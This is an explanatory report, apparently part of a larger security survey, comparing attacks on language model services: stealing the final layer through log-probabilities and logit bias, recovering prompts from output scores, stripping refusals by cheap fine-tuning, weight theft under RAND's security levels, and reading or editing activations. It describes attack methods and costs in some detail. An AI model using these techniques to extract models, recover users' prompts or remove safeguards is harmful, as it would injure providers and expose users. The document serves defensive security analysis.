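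Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. These probabilities can reveal part of the model because the final layer turns a fairly short internal state into a much longer list of token scores.

Suppose a toy model has a final state of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens. The first two tokens' scores are the two numbers, and the third token's score is their sum. The state (2, 3) gives the scores 2, 3 and 5, while (4, 1) gives 4, 1 and 5. Someone who sees only the scores can work out that two numbers determine all three, and therefore that the model's width is 2.

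Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used the same idea on commercial models. They collected a list of scores for each of many prompts and counted how many of the lists were independent. The count stops growing when it reaches the model's width. The same calculation gives the final layer's weights, up to an unknown linear transformation.

OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers could push four other tokens into the top five, read their log-probabilities and subtract the amount they had added. They repeated this until they had the scores for all the tokens.

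In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini et al. (2024) extracted the final layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12, with OpenAI's permission. They also measured the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They did not extract that model's final layer, but estimated that doing so would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for another. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096.

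The attack steals only the final layer, not the whole model. In Llama-3.1-8B, that layer has about 524 million weights, or 6.5% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it, because the calculation fails when it reaches the model's nonlinear functions. They also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer.

Google and then OpenAI restricted requests that combine changed scores with log-probabilities. The researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), explains that these restrictions make the attack more expensive but not impossible. Without log-probabilities, their best method needed 3.7 requests per score instead of 0.25. Anthropic had never let customers change the scores, so its models weren't vulnerable to it.

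Newer models often return less. In July 2025, Microsoft listed both features as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models on its Azure service. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers can't request token probabilities while reasoning is on, and they can't turn it off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. They can turn it off in three other GPT-6 models.

Where a service does return probabilities, 20 of them from one request can reveal which number format the model uses for its scores, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues show in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. An operator would be unlikely to notice that request. Extracting a whole layer should be easier to spot because it takes millions of requests, many with unusual settings.

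### Recovering a prompt from outputs

Output probabilities also contain information about the prompt. Let h be the final state, p_i the probability of token i, and w_i that token's row of weights in the final layer. Then

log p_i − log p_j = (w_i − w_j)·h

Subtracting one token's log-probability from another's cancels the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, so each difference measures h, the model's final activation vector, along one direction. An attacker who has as many independent differences as h has numbers knows h up to an unknown linear transformation. A service that returns enough probabilities therefore gives its customers a transformed copy of one activation vector per generated token, even if it offers no direct access to activations.

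Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used this in PILS, a method described in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. They trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from these measurements over as many as 64 generated tokens. Using several tokens helps because a model may not use part of the prompt until later in its answer. PILS exactly recovered 60% of programming prompts to Llama 2 Chat, compared with 17% for the best earlier method, which used only the text of the answers.

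That was its best result on a chat model. On a set of more general requests, it recovered 13% exactly. A version that used 32 generated tokens recovered 57% of the programming prompts to Llama 2 Chat, but only 22% of those to Llama 3 Instruct. PILS also transferred poorly between models. When trained on Llama 2 and used on Mistral 7B, it did worse than the text-based method.

An attacker can easily get outputs that depend on a service's system prompt, but normally can't see the outputs of another user's conversation. PILS was much less successful with system prompts. Even after further training on 50 examples of each kind, its token F1 was only 51 on one set and 44 on another.

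Text alone reveals even less. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-4o four examples of outputs paired with their prompts, then asked it to infer the prompts behind other outputs. It recovered 4.3% of users' prompts exactly and none of the system prompts.

Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, measured how much the probabilities help an attacker who has the model's weights. They hid random sequences of fewer than four tokens and generated 100 tokens of output from a small model.

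| What the attacker sees for each output token | Sequences recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| Only the text | 17% |
| The score of the likeliest token | 69% |
| The five highest scores | 88% |
| All 50,257 scores | 94% |

Returning a single score per token therefore revealed much of what the full list would have. Real prompts are much longer, and recovery became harder with each extra token.

### Fine-tuning

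A small amount of training can weaken a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that ten harmful examples were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's training service. They also found that harmless training data could weaken refusals somewhat, much as harmless steering vectors can. In 2024, Dmitrii Volkov reported removing the safety training from Llama 3 8B in one minute and from the 70B version in 30 minutes, using one graphics processor.

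Unlike the effects of steering, the effects of fine-tuning persist after a restart and carry over to every copy of the model. If fine-tuning has removed the model's refusals, someone can train them back in, but only if they know that something is wrong.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider, the provider normally creates a separate version for that customer, so any damage is limited to the customer and users of their product. The provider can inspect the training examples and test the result, though harmful examples that look harmless can pass inspection. Nobody can inspect what a person does to their own copy of an open-weight model.

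OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, new customers have been unable to start fine-tuning since May 2026, and the remaining customers won't be able to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, so a harmful one could outlast the training service. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists fine-tuning as unsupported for the company's most capable model.

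### Stolen weights

A thief with the weights can run the model without the provider's classifiers, logs or account bans. They can fine-tune it, edit its activations and study it for as long as they like, and the provider can't take the copy back. Someone who steals a company's private model may also recover personal details the model memorised during training.

In May 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. It identified 38 ways to attack the systems that hold weights and defined five security levels according to whom each should keep out:

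- **SL1:** amateurs
- **SL2:** most professional attackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort
- **SL3:** criminal groups and insiders
- **SL4:** most standard operations by the institutions with the strongest hacking abilities, such as leading intelligence agencies
- **SL5:** most of those institutions' top-priority operations

These levels concern the theft of weights, so a high level doesn't mean that users' prompts are equally safe. For example, limits on outgoing data protect weights much better than activations. At 10 kilobytes per second, copying the weights of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 18 days, and copying a model with 744 billion one-byte weights would take more than two years.

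At the same speed, an intruder could copy one layer's states for a 1,000-token prompt in about 14 minutes. If they could reconstruct the text before sending it out, sending those 4 kilobytes of text would take less than a second. Other measures in a high security level, such as vetting staff and isolating servers, would protect both weights and activations.

### Does editing activations add risk if someone has the weights?

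One argument holds that activation editing adds no risk, because anyone who has the weights can do as much by changing them. For a person's own copy, this is nearly right. Suppose a layer computes Wx + b, where b is a constant vector. Adding a steering vector v to its output gives

(Wx + b) + v = Wx + (b + v)

The person could get the same result by changing the constant once. Projection works similarly. If v is a unit vector, removing that direction from Wx gives

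Wx − v(v·Wx) = (W − vvᵀW)x

so the person can replace W with a new matrix. To remove the direction from the whole residual stream, they would have to do this for every matrix that writes to it. Activation editing is still convenient, because it needs no training and the person can switch it on for one answer or one token. But it doesn't let them do much that they couldn't do otherwise.

The argument fails for other people's prompts. Anyone can download the same Llama weights that a hospital runs, but to read a conversation on the hospital's server, they also need the activations or cache from that conversation. Having the weights makes those activations more dangerous, because the most accurate inversion methods require the weights. A thief who stole a closed model last year could use it to decode activations stolen today, as long as the provider still runs the same version.

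It also fails for a live service where the intruder can change memory or caches but can't export or replace the model. A company that stores caches may have no access to the model file, and the server may reject any file without a valid signature. The company could still alter a stored key or value, unless the operator uses authenticated encryption. A private copy of the same model would help the company prepare the change, but it wouldn't affect the hospital's patients until the company altered their cache.

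The added risk depends mainly on whose computation someone can edit. Rules for open-weight models should probably put little emphasis on activation editing by itself, since fine-tuning is already quick and cheap. An operator should treat write access to a running model as a separate risk, even if the model's weights are public.

### Is activation access as dangerous as stealing the weights?

Some kinds of activation access can do as much harm as weight theft, but most can't. Someone who reads the activations from one request learns about a single conversation, but reading them from every request for a month may reveal the secrets of millions of people. That is probably worse for those people than theft of the weights would be. Neither kind of access provides a model that the intruder can run, though they could try to train an imitation.

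An intruder who edits activations can make the provider's model work for them or against its users, but only while they have access. If the provider finds the altered program, restores a clean version and clears the caches, the intruder has to break in again to alter more answers. The cleanup doesn't undo earlier harm, such as a patient having taken the wrong dose.

Changing passwords doesn't stop a thief who has already copied the weights from running the model. This matters most for a closed model that can give unusually good help with serious crimes. An open-weight model's weights are already public, so the greater concern is an intruder who can read or edit activations on the server.

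An intruder who controls the serving program is an exception. They can normally read every request, edit every answer and load the weights, so activation access and weight theft are no longer separate attacks. A limit on outgoing data may still stop them from copying the weights out, in which case activation access is the more urgent problem because they can use it immediately.

### Which comparisons rest on experiments?

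Several studies have tested two or three kinds of access on the same models. Their results depend heavily on the particular attack:

- **Prompts and activation writing:** In Xiong and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, software that rewrote prompts got far more harmful answers than the JSON steering vector did on its own, and using both got the most. The vector had a harmless purpose, so one built to defeat refusals might have done better.
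- **Fine-tuning and activation writing:** Cao and colleagues found that steering weakened refusals more than the fine-tuning from which they had made the vectors. But that fine-tuning taught models to write insecure code, not to comply with harmful requests, so this doesn't show that steering is stronger in general.
- **Prompts, activation writing and fine-tuning:** Charnock and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Che and colleagues as evidence that access to activations makes safety tests more effective. Che and colleagues attacked models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge. They used five attacks through prompts or other inputs and six that changed activations or weights. At most 16 steps of fine-tuning easily undid the forgetting.
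- **Outputs and activation reading:** With GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues' SipIt recovered all 100 ten-token prompts in one test from the hidden states. Skapars and colleagues recovered only 0.2% of ten-token inputs from the output scores. Both attacks used the model's weights. The first test used text from web pages and the second used random tokens, so the comparison isn't exact.

The gap in the last comparison is large because SipIt can recover the prompt's tokens one at a time. Someone with only the outputs has to find them all together, since every score depends on the whole prompt. This is good evidence that a full set of activations reveals more about a prompt than output probabilities do.

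None of these studies tests all six kinds of access on one model. The table's entries for how long an attack lasts and how many users it affects are mostly inferred from how the systems work. These inferences are fairly safe. For example, a stolen weights file outlasts an edit to a cache that the software deletes an hour later.

It is much less certain how easily an operator would notice each attack. Researchers have tested detectors for particular attacks, but these studies don't compare how often real operators catch someone copying weights with how often they catch someone copying activations. Activations are small, which is a good reason to expect that copying them is harder to catch. But copying weights could be harder to catch if the operator closely monitors access to the cache store but not transfers of model files.
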